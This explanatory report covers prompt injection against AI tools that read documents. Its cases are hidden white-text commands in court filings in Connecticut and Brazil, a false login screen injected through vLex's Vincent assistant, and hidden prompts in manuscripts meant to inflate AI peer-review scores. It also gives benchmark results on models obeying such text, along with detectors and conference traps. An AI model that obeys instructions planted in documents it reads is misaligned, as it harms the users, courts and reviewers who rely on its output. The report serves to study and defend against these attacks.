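No one has reported testing any of the three document attacks on printed pages. Printing and scanning alter colours, blur edges and shift the page slightly, which would probably disrupt changes calculated for exact pixels. But research on other vision systems has found altered objects that still fooled a model when photographed, so a company can't rely on printing and scanning to remove the attack. JPEG compression is also largely untested as a defence. Xu and colleagues tried it on ordinary watermarks, where it improved results in some cases and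 worsened them in others, probably because it also blurred the text.

### Defences that researchers have tested

Shereen and colleagues tried three defences for document search. The first was to give the VLM five pages instead of one, so that genuine pages could outweigh the poisoned one. This stopped attacks designed for a single page. When the researchers redesigned the attack for five pages, it worked again with CLIP, though less well than before.

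The second defence used another VLM to judge whether the pages and the answer were relevant to the question. Two of the three judges gave almost every attacked answer a very low score. Attacks optimised to fool one judge usually succeeded, but they didn't fool the others. The researchers conclude that a judge does not make the system robust, but their results suggest that one could still be useful if the attacker doesn't know which model it is.

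The third defence, rewording the question, made almost no difference. It reduced how often ColPali put the poisoned page first from 60% to 20%, but that is only a drop from three of five attempts to one. All the VLMs and search models in these tests had fewer than four billion parameters.

A more fundamental defence is to build the model with a vision encoder trained to resist altered images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. On TextVQA, which asks about text in everyday photographs, the standard version answered 42.9% of questions correctly on clean images and none under the strongest attack. With the best of the resistant encoders, it answered 42.3% correctly on clean images and 17.8% under the same attack, which still removed more than half of the correct answers.

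The resistant encoders that worked best were trained on altered images paired with text from the web. When Malik and colleagues instead took the standard model and trained it further on altered images, its average accuracy on clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and it still got nothing right under the strongest attack.

Companies usually can't retrain a commercial model, but they can add random noise to an image before sending it. In the same study, this raised the standard model's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the resistant models, with little loss on clean images. This is probably because random changes disturb the precise pattern that an optimised image depends on, while a clean image doesn't depend on such a pattern. The defence still worked against attackers who knew about the noise and allowed for it, but not against attackers with full access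 who could adapt to the whole defence.

Malik and colleagues used slight changes spread over the whole picture, whereas WASP makes stronger changes inside visible letters, so noise may be less effective against WASP. They also did not test document pages, where noise strong enough to disrupt an attack might hide a decimal point.

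## What has happened in courts and law firms?

The known incidents in law used much cruder methods than an optimised watermark. Filings in Connecticut and Brazil contained commands to AI in white text on a white background, and a security company used the same method to make a legal research assistant display a false login screen. Nobody has shown that these incidents changed a ruling or exposed a client's data. The hidden text was meant for software that extracts characters from a file, so even a model without vision could be at risk.

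At least one judge, Schlegel of a Louisiana appeals court, had considered something similar. In November 2025, Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether litigants would hide instructions in filings to influence the summaries that AI tools give judges. Schlegel called it a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a healthcare company in Connecticut over access to health records. The chief clerk had refused his request for a default, which is a ruling against a party that fails to take a required step. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a new motion for one. Under the heading and at the end, it contained instructions in white text for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and help reverse the clerk's decision. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of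 the instructions.

Judge Walter Spader found the text because he was working from paper copies. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), he noticed that the two filings had more blank space than Elliott's other filings. White text is invisible in print but still takes up room. Text stored off the page would have left no gap, so he could have missed a more skilful attempt.

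Reports differ on the size of the type. Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) gives it as 3 points, while Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* gives it as 4. The judge, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), called it only "tiny-point type".

On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. Elliott then hid material in three more filings, two of them on the morning of the hearing. The hidden material included nonsense, a greeting and a link to a video, but no commands to AI. At the hearing he said that he had been auditing the court's AI as a "dutiful citizen" and that the later messages were a joke.

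He defended the audit in an email to Koebler, arguing that nobody would find the instruction if the court used no AI, and that the instruction would expose any AI use. But a person did find it, and he also left out the most serious possibility, that an AI would follow the instruction and a judge would rely on the result. For a real audit, he could have asked for something harmless, such as an unusual word in the summary, instead of a decision in his favour.

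Spader didn't believe Elliott. The hidden text had no effect on the ruling, because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, but he punished Elliott for the attempt. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that he compared it to an ex parte communication, in which one side approaches the judge without the other side's knowledge. He also pointed out that Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in visible text.

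The sanction, issued on 6 August, was mild. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office, but his case continues. eDiscovery Today's *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* (2026) suggests that he was treated leniently. The law firm Alston & Bird says the order prevents further attempts because prompt injection is "an inherently digital tactic". White text disappears when printed, but if the clerk's office scans the paper, a VLM could still read an instruction in very small or faint type.

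### The labour court in Parauapebas

Spader found no American decision on hidden commands, so he cited one from Brazil. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers who had signed a worker's claim for unpaid wages and overtime. The claim contained a command in white text for any AI to respond to the claim superficially and not challenge its documents, whatever other commands the AI received.

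The court was using Galileu, a generative AI system. According to Marques's *Prompt injection*, it helps judges and their staff draft rulings in all of Brazil's labour courts. The AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* reports that the system alerted the judge and blocked the hidden text from being processed. The judge then examined the text himself before imposing any penalty.

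The fine was about R$84,000, or US$16,000. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes this as 10% of the award, but it was probably 10% of the amount claimed. An article published by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso bar association, puts the claim at R$842,500.87 and says the court upheld only part of it. The court also reported the lawyers to the bar and to the regional labour court's internal affairs department. It cleared their client, who lacked the legal knowledge and the access to alter the document. The Tom's Hardware account relies on the court's version of events and includes no response from the lawyers.

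The court treated the text as an attempt to manipulate AI systems into helping the worker's side. But the defendant normally responds to a claim and challenges its documents, so the command may have been aimed at software used by the employer's lawyers. The employer never responded to the claim, and the worker would have won much of it anyway.

Galileu's success in this case doesn't show how often it catches such text, because a command it missed might never come to light. Brazilian institutions are treating hidden commands as a continuing problem. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Rondônia bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hiding commands in another filing. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), which gives guidance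 to judges in Minas Gerais, classes hidden prompts as a form of bad-faith litigation. The courts of Acre adopted that guidance and a security protocol against prompt injection in July, according to CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

### A false login screen in Vincent

The third incident was a security test of Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research platform vLex. PromptArmor, a company that shares its name with one of the detectors tested on resumes, ran the test. It published the results in December 2025, a month after the software company Clio bought vLex for $1 billion.

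PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a scenario in which a lawyer uploads a study of case law found online. The document contains an invented witness quotation in white text, and the quotation includes web code. When the lawyer asks Vincent, vLex's AI assistant, to list the direct quotations, Vincent includes the invented one, and the lawyer's browser runs the code as if it were part of vLex's page. A copy of the vLex login screen then covers the chat, and any password typed into it goes to the attacker.

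PromptArmor demonstrated all of these steps. It also showed that a script in Vincent's answer could run in the user's browser and display session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. It said further attacks were possible, such as stealing those cookies to reach client data or taking data without the user clicking on anything, but did not report carrying them out.

An earlier version of the report, PromptArmor's *CaseBreak*, had "RCE" (remote code execution) in its headline, a term that often means an attacker can run programs on a company's servers. The later version rules that out and says the findings did not include access to other customers' data. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published, and neither version mentions a real victim.

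The hidden text in this test was a false quotation and contained no instructions for Vincent. Vincent did what the user had asked, so making it ignore commands in documents would not have been enough. The more serious fault was in the software around the model, which let the browser treat text from an uploaded file as part of vLex's page.

### Why the outcomes differed

Mondaq compares the incidents by whether anything screened the document and what the AI could do with its output. The table also shows whether an AI was reading the document.

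| | Was an AI reading? | Did software screen the file? | What could the system do? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Not at the court | No | Nothing | No effect on the ruling |
| Parauapebas | Yes | Yes, and it blocked the text | Help draft rulings | Attempt failed |
| Vincent | Yes, in a test | Nothing stopped the text | Display web pages and run scripts in the browser | False login screen, since fixed |

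Mondaq concludes that the Connecticut attempt was by far the least dangerous. That is right about its effect on the court, but Elliott addressed the text to any AI reader, and the company's lawyers received the same filings. It is not publicly known whether they used AI on the filings. If they did, a skewed summary could have weakened their response without the judge learning of it.

No harm from hidden text has been proven, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a command that worked would have produced an ordinary-looking summary. The two court cases came to light because a judge noticed a gap on a page and because Galileu raised an alert. Lawyers have also tried hidden commands on various AI models, and Techdirt reports that some models quickly flagged them while others did not.

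The evidence doesn't show that the practice is common, though Spader wrote that it is "now everywhere". The best count is of resumes, about 1% of which had hidden text, and few of those contained commands. There seems to be no similar count for court filings.

Connecticut's protection may not last either, because it depends on the court not using AI on filings. Other courts are already adopting AI tools that summarise filings. Spader himself used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). That ruling quotes the hidden command, so Gemini presumably received that command too, as visible text.

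### Documents from the other side

Lawyers can't refuse to open documents from an opponent, who may gain if the lawyers misread them. Spader warned that "any incoming document", such as an opponent's disclosure, a witness statement or an expert report, could corrupt an AI's output.

Suppose a customer sues Larkfield over late deliveries, and Larkfield has to disclose 50,000 emails. The customer's lawyers use an AI tool to pick out the 2,000 that matter. Someone at Larkfield has hidden a line in one damaging email telling the tool to mark it as irrelevant. If the tool follows this instruction, it will leave the email among the 48,000 that nobody plans to read.

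The lawyers may check a random sample of the rejected emails, which is a good way to estimate how many relevant ones the tool missed. But a sample of 500 would include that particular email with a probability of only

500 ÷ 48,000 ≈ 1%

so a check designed for ordinary errors would almost certainly miss a single targeted one.

Contract review carries a different risk, that a client signs terms they have misunderstood. Suppose Larkfield's draft limits its liability to £50,000 on the page, but the extracted text reads £500,000. The customer's lawyer asks an AI assistant to summarise the main risks and passes the higher figure on to the customer, who then signs the contract with the lower one. A lawyer who read the liability clause on the page would catch the error, and checking the original is easier with a 20-page contract than with 50,000 emails.

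An opponent who tries this takes a considerable risk. The altered file stays in the other side's hands as evidence, and in the email example the customer may have its own copy of the original. A lawyer who is caught could also lose the right to practise. These risks may deter most professionals, but the Brazilian case suggests that they won't deter all.

Hidden instructions can also come from sources other than opponents. Mondaq's article on the sanction warns that a client's own documents could contain them, and the file in the Vincent test was supposedly legal research from the web. PromptArmor advises firms to ban uploads from unverified websites. That is reasonable for research, but firms can't ban documents that a lawyer has to review for a case.

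### Competence, confidentiality and candour

Lawyers' existing duties cover much of this, although courts have mostly applied them to what an AI produces, usually a brief that cites decisions the AI invented. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found that two lawyers had breached their duties over a brief that a junior colleague had prepared with AI. The senior lawyer had not read the cases cited, and the local lawyer had signed the brief without checking them. Lawyers who delegate work to a colleague who uses AI therefore still have a duty to check it.

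**Competence** also requires attention to what goes into the tool. Spader wrote that lawyers and people representing themselves must know and "review what they feed into these systems", as well as what comes out. A Connecticut rule of June 2026 requires filers to verify AI output, but he noted that such a rule doesn't apply to someone who manipulates the input. A lawyer could confirm that every case in an AI summary exists and still not notice that hidden text had made the tool omit the strongest argument against the client.

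Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* recommends inspecting filings and disclosed material for invisible text. Alston & Bird suggests copying a PDF's text into a plain text editor and comparing AI output with the original file. Copying the text would have exposed Elliott's commands, but this method is less reliable for other split-view files because programs can differ in what they extract. Harris Beach Murtha says that OCR also picks up white text, but OCR run on the rendered page would miss it. This is why tools such as PhantomLint can use OCR to expose hidden text.

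Comparing a summary with its source can reveal smaller problems too. The writer at eDiscovery Today asked ChatGPT to summarise Spader's decision. According to the summary, Elliott's hidden link led to a SpongeBob SquarePants video. The decision mentions only a Nosferatu video, so the writer thought ChatGPT had made this up. Koebler reports that the link led to a SpongeBob scene featuring Nosferatu. ChatGPT was right about the video, but a lawyer who relied on the summary would have attributed to the judge something he never wrote.

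The American Bar Association's model rules on confidentiality require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. This duty covers more than the often-discussed risk of typing client secrets into a public chatbot. The Vincent test shows that it also matters when a firm uploads someone else's document, because a stolen password could open the client files stored on the same platform. PromptArmor advises firms to keep untrusted documents in collections that only authorised people can see, because one bad file in a shared collection could affect any colleague who asks a question about it.

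**Candour** means honesty towards the court. Hiding a command in a filing breaches this duty, even if no AI reads the file. Spader relied on the duty and on the court's inherent power over its own proceedings. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that he also found the conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification that Connecticut requires of everyone who files. He allowed Elliott some latitude for his lack of legal training, but that latitude did not cover misuse of the court process.

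If a lawyer's AI tool has been manipulated into producing a false summary, unknowingly repeating the error in court would not by itself break New York's Rule 3.3, which prohibits lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a court. But the rule also requires them to correct a material false statement once they know about it. Denying the problem makes matters worse. Ropes & Gray describes a New York case in which defence lawyers, accused of citing invented cases, "vehemently" denied using unchecked AI. Their brief opposing sanctions contained even more invented citations, and they eventually admitted using an AI tool and not checking that brief before filing it.

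## Can authors manipulate AI-assisted peer review?

Scientists hid instructions to AI in their manuscripts a year before Elliott did so in a court filing. In experiments, a line of white text often raises the score a model gives a paper if the software extracts the text. This affects the review only if the reviewer accepts the model's score. Calculated changes to a paper's figures can also raise scores, although researchers have shown this only on open models. Nobody has shown that either method got a real paper accepted.

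### The discovery of July 2025

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most were in computer science. The idea seems to have spread from a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested it as protection against harsh AI reviews.

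Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint site arXiv for known phrases and found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline of which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, so the authors probably copied them from one another.

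Lin calls the count a lower bound. His search could find only wording he already knew, and an author who removed the text before posting the paper would have left no trace. He found no examples on four other preprint sites or in peer-reviewed papers.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) later reported on prompts for AI reviewers in published, peer-reviewed papers. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article from a biomechanics journal after its authors confirmed that they had inserted hidden instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). The article's publication doesn't prove that the instructions worked, because its reviewers may not have used AI.

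### Were they traps for lazy reviewers?

Some authors said they were trying to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. A Waseda University professor in Japan who co-wrote one of the manuscripts called the text a counter to "lazy reviewers", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. On this view, the instruction can affect only reviewers who are already cheating.

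Lin replies that a real trap would expose the AI without helping the author, for example by making it review a different paper. The instructions he found consistently helped the authors. They would also have made poor traps, because an author who receives a glowing review can't tell whether an AI wrote it or a person liked the paper. Elliott's "audit" of the Connecticut court had a similar weakness.

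Opinions differ on how serious the offence is. Lin classes it as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than misconduct, and says motives probably ranged from naive copying to calculated manipulation. Gitanjali Yadav, an Indian biologist quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, thinks it should count as misconduct.

### Does hidden text raise the score?

A favourable AI review of a paper with hidden instructions is little evidence that the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the real instructions and found that the model praised the paper just as much without it. The model also still listed negatives when the instruction told it not to. A fair test therefore has to compare reviews of the same paper with and without the hidden text.

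*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested such attacks on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Ten models reviewed every paper three times: once unaltered, once with a short text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and once with a text that criticized it and asked for low scores. The table shows the share of papers that each of six models rated "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

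| Model | Unaltered | Positive instruction | Negative instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Six of the ten models accepted at least 85% of the unaltered papers, although Keuper had told them that ICLR accepts fewer than 25%. This left the positive instruction little room to raise the acceptance rate, so the effect of the negative one is better evidence that the models obeyed. Llama and DeepSeek were failing at the task as a whole, since more than half of their ratings were numbers that don't exist on the review form, so their apparent resistance to the instructions is misleading.

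The wording matters too. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed instructions, copied from the real manuscripts, with optimised ones. An AI model optimised each instruction by reading the resulting review and rewriting the instruction, for up to three rounds. The test used 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, which human reviewers had given an average of 5.12 out of 10.

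| Model | No instruction | Best fixed instruction | Best optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

The optimised scores are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues recorded the highest score from any round. Even so, optimised instructions raised GPT-5's scores almost no more than the best fixed instruction did. A direct command to ignore earlier instructions hardly affected GPT-5, but one that resembled official reviewing guidelines raised its score by 1.24 points. Developers have probably trained it to recognise the better-known commands.

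A paper usually has several reviewers, which limits the effect. Suppose three people give a paper an average of 5.1 and the fourth reviewer copies DeepSeek's score. Without hidden text the paper's average is

(3 × 5.1 + 7.06) ÷ 4 ≈ 5.6

and with an optimised instruction it is

(3 × 5.1 + 10) ÷ 4 ≈ 6.3

The reviewer's use of DeepSeek adds about half a point to the review score, and the attack adds about 0.7 more. On ICLR's scale, 5 is a borderline reject and 6 a borderline accept, so increases of this size could change the outcome for a borderline paper.

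*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of manipulation methods. It tested 15 strategies on 13 models, using 200 documents for the eight open models and 50 for the five commercial ones. Some were blank conference templates, since a model that accepts a blank template is clearly inventing its merits. The most effective strategy raised the acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open model, by 86%. No strategy changed GPT-5's acceptance rate, and the largest increase for any commercial model was 13%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Invented endorsements sometimes lowered a document's score.

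GPT-5-mini also accepted no more papers under any of these strategies, yet Keuper's short text raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100%. The two studies used different instructions, papers and scoring forms, so a model that resists manipulation in one test isn't necessarily safe. The reviewer's request may also matter, since hidden instructions had no effect in Lin's informal testing when he explicitly asked for criticism.

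All three experiments gave the models extracted text rather than page images. Keuper separately checked which tools pass hidden text on. ChatGPT's web service and two programs that read the PDF directly passed it on. Gemini's web service and an OCR program working from page images did not.

### PaperGuard: attacks on text and figures

Rendering can't remove an attack that is part of a figure. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests both routes with PaperGuard, a benchmark released in June 2026. It contains 1,136 papers, 605 from ICLR and 531 from the publisher F1000Research, whose papers in the benchmark cover biomedicine and physics. The researchers chose papers that reviewers had rejected or leaned strongly towards rejecting, because these have the most to gain from manipulation. They extracted each paper's main text and cropped out the figures that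 show its methods or main results.

The models scored each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, including soundness, originality and clarity, with one score for the paper overall. Zhao and colleagues report two measures. An attack succeeds if the overall score rises by at least one point. The total score change is

sum over the eight aspects of (score with attack − score without)

They give its maximum as 80, but a score that starts at 1 can rise by only 9, so the true maximum is 72.

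**Instructions in the text.** The researchers wrote 12 kinds of instruction, from direct requests to false claims of authority, and put one at the beginning or end of each paper. The table also shows the change in the average number of critical comments per review.

| Model | Success rate | Total score change | Critical comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | +14.14 | −2.62 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 76% | +9.95 | −3.26 |
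| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | +7.93 | −1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73% | +7.11 | −2.43 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | +6.65 | −1.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | +9.40 | −2.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | +4.16 | −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 46% | +5.05 | +0.11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's total of 14.14 is about 1.8 points per aspect. The attacks worked mostly by removing criticism. Mistral Small's reviews lost more than three critical comments on average and gained no positive ones, so an editor might see a short list of weaknesses and no suspicious praise.

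Zhao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. Their results fit this, but GPT-5 resisted well in the other two studies, and PaperGuard tested no OpenAI model that recent. They don't report how often a score rises by a point when a model reviews the same unaltered paper twice, so some of the successes may be ordinary variation.

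The researchers also used white-box access to two small open models to optimise strings of characters that look like gibberish to a person but raise the score. This succeeded 78% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 52% with DeepSeek-R1 8B, slightly more often than plain instructions did.

**Altered figures.** The last attack slightly changes the pixels of a figure to raise the score, without changing the text. Computing these changes takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers used a sample of 120 papers and three open models with about 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, Janus-Pro and LLaVA-1.5). Total scores rose by 9 to 14 points, depending on the model and the method.

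The altered figures also worked on models they weren't made for. Figures prepared on Janus-Pro or LLaVA raised the scores given by three larger open models (24 to 32 billion parameters) by 5 to 9 points. Resizing and compressing the images, as a submission system might, reduced the effect by about 27%.

The altered figures transferred much better than WASP's optimised watermarks did between model families. This may be because a score depends on a general impression of the paper, while WASP had to stop a model from reading a particular fact. Han and colleagues compared WASP with random noise, but Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison, so part of the increase might come from any disturbance to the figure. They also did not test the altered figures on a commercial model or on fully rendered pages, so the experiment doesn't show that an author could sway Claude or GPT this way.

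They also describe a simpler attack, which puts readable instructions in a figure, but they give no success rate for it. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who added a visible line of text to document images and found that the attack worked on several leading models.

### PaperGuard's defence

A single sentence is easy to lose in a 30-page paper, so PaperGuard's defence checks the paper in pieces:

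1. It splits the paper into short passages and separate figures.
2. It turns each piece into a vector and finds the pieces most similar to a library of known attacks.
3. A language model judges whether each of those pieces is really an instruction to a reviewer or only discusses such attacks.

In the main test, a third of the papers were clean, a third contained attacks from the library and a third contained attacks not in it. The defence caught 92.9% of the attacked papers and flagged no clean ones. It also found the hidden text in all 17 of Lin's manuscripts whose source files were available, and flagged none of 30 clean papers about attacks on AI.

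Zhao and colleagues call PaperGuard's defence the only practical solution, but some of their own results favour simply asking GPT-4o whether a paper contains such an instruction. When they reworded the attacks to look unfamiliar, PaperGuard's defence caught all of them but flagged 5% of clean papers, while GPT-4o caught 95% and flagged no clean papers. As with resumes, false alarms matter most when few files are affected. If 1% of 10,000 submissions contained an instruction, at these rates PaperGuard's defence would wrongly flag 495 papers, while GPT-4o would miss five and wrongly flag none. However, results from this simpler method evidently depend a great deal on the test. GPT-4o found only 11 of Lin's 17 manuscripts, and in the main test the language model judge flagged every clean paper.

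The defence is harder to assess for figures. Altered pixels contain no instruction for a language model to recognise, so the researchers counted an attack as detected if the search returned a known attack of the same type. By that measure, the defence caught 90.3% of these attacks. The researchers list the false-alarm rate as 0.10 in a table that mixes fractions and percentages, so it could mean 10% or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 honest papers, the defence would wrongly flag 1,000 at the higher rate and 10 at the lower.

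A warning in the reviewer's prompt lowered the success rate of attacks by at most five percentage points, and it also lowered the total scores of clean papers by 3 to 4 points. Zhou and colleagues had better results when they asked DeepSeek to look for hidden instructions before scoring. It found 99 of 100, but only 24 when they wrote new instructions designed to avoid detection.

### Gaming the review without hiding anything

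Authors may be able to manipulate AI reviews without hidden text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded only the abstract of each paper, leaving the science unchanged. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had originally recommended rejection. It raised review scores on a 10-point scale by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. Rewording took about five minutes and cost $1 for a 10-page paper.

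Neither rendering nor a hidden-text detector can stop this kind of manipulation, because the person and the model read the same abstract. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. A rule against hidden instructions therefore covers only the kind of manipulation that is most obvious and easiest to punish.

### Traps set by organisers

Conference organisers have also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who use AI. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that AI probably generated 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, 2026) found that software for detecting AI-written prose can't settle individual cases. A hidden instruction can make the AI leave a mark in its review that organisers know to look for.

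The main experimental evidence comes from a study by Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin, published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they ran 100 papers through ChatGPT and Gemini and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, to refuse the task or to send the reviewer to an outside web page each worked more than 98% of the time. An instruction to mark the review with lookalike letters from another alphabet worked 94% of the time with ChatGPT and 88% with Gemini.

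An earlier version, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026), reported lower rates from 5,600 experiments, 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini. The Gemini figures in both versions are surprising because Keuper found that Gemini's web service ignored white and tiny text, and Liu and Ming found the same kind of protection on short files. The Turin team may have accessed Gemini by a different route or tested a different version of the service.

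#### ICML 2026

ICML has used hidden instructions on a large scale to detect reviewers who broke its rules on language models. It assigned each reviewer to Policy A, which bans language models, or Policy B, which allows some help from them. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B was assigned to Policy A. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers picked two phrases at random for every paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI to include both in its review. The chance of picking a given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer is very unlikely to write both by accident.

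The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all reviews but a higher share of those under Policy A. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer, an author who reviews other papers in return for submitting, had broken the rule. The rejected papers may have been sound, and some of their co-authors presumably knew nothing about the reviews.

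The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. Reviewers also knew about the trap for almost the whole review period, and could have avoided detection by retyping the review, removing the hidden text or giving the model page images.

Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review. They mention reviewers who admitted the violation, but none whom the organisers later cleared. The calculation accounts for phrases appearing in a review by coincidence, which is the main risk with random phrases, but it doesn't establish how much of a review the AI wrote or whether the reviewer had read the paper.

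#### NeurIPS 2026

At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, the trap led a reviewer to blame innocent authors. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer converted a paper to a Word document, which made the hidden instruction visible. He assumed its authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation only after finding an instruction in a second paper and reading about the trap online. Auer suspects other reviewers have made the same mistake. The organisers say they tell reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't protect papers whose reviewers don't report it.

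The phrases may also be riskier for reviewers than ICML's, because a person could easily write one that The Transmitter quotes, "The claims of the paper". The organisers declined to discuss the method in detail, and the article gives no count of reviewers caught.

Supporters and critics of the traps disagree mainly about trust. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, told The Transmitter that researchers were tired of pasted AI reviews and overwhelmingly supported the effort. Auer objects to treating reviewers as suspects. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post, objects on practical grounds that reviewers will check for the hidden text next year. If AI services switch to page images or start ignoring hidden instructions, both the authors' trick and the organisers' trap will stop working.

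### What the rules allow

Conferences increasingly treat instructions that authors hide in papers as an offence in their own right. ICLR 2026 explicitly forbids them, according to Keuper. ICML lists prompt injection as abuse of peer review in its 2026 rules and threatens "cascading desk rejections", in which organisers can reject an author's other papers without review because of one offence. The rules for reviewers vary much more.

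| Venue | What reviewers may do with AI |
|---|---|
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Nothing |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Use it to understand the paper and related work, and to polish the review |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Use it for background research, but not upload the paper |
| Elsevier and Cell Press (July 2025) | Nothing |
| Springer Nature and Wiley (July 2025) | Make limited use of it and disclose this |

The publishers' rules come from Lin and may have changed since. He also cites a study of the top 100 medical journals, in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the conference's AI policy may have all their own submissions rejected.

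ICML may eventually have evidence on which of its two policies works better. According to its *LLM Policy*, it assigned some reviewers to the policies at random, partly to compare the outcomes. ICML decided to offer both on weaker evidence, since only 74 of the 500 reviewers who received the final survey answered it, according to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*.

### Should AI review papers at all?

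One argument for allowing AI in peer review is the workload. ICML 2026 received over 33,000 submissions, and reviewers are tired. Lin argues that a ban is impractical because nobody can reliably detect AI assistance, so it is better to allow its use openly. AI scores are also somewhat informative. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5's scores for unaltered papers correlated with human scores at 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

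The usual objections to AI review are that uploading a manuscript breaches confidentiality and that a person should be accountable for the judgment. In the experiments, many models were also too generous even when nobody manipulated them, and models rarely noticed when a figure contradicted the text. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that AI review will also affect research itself, because authors will do more of whatever the tools check, such as preregistering their studies, and less of what the tools don't reward, such as better theory or exploratory work. This could happen even if the AI only informs human reviewers and nobody cheats.

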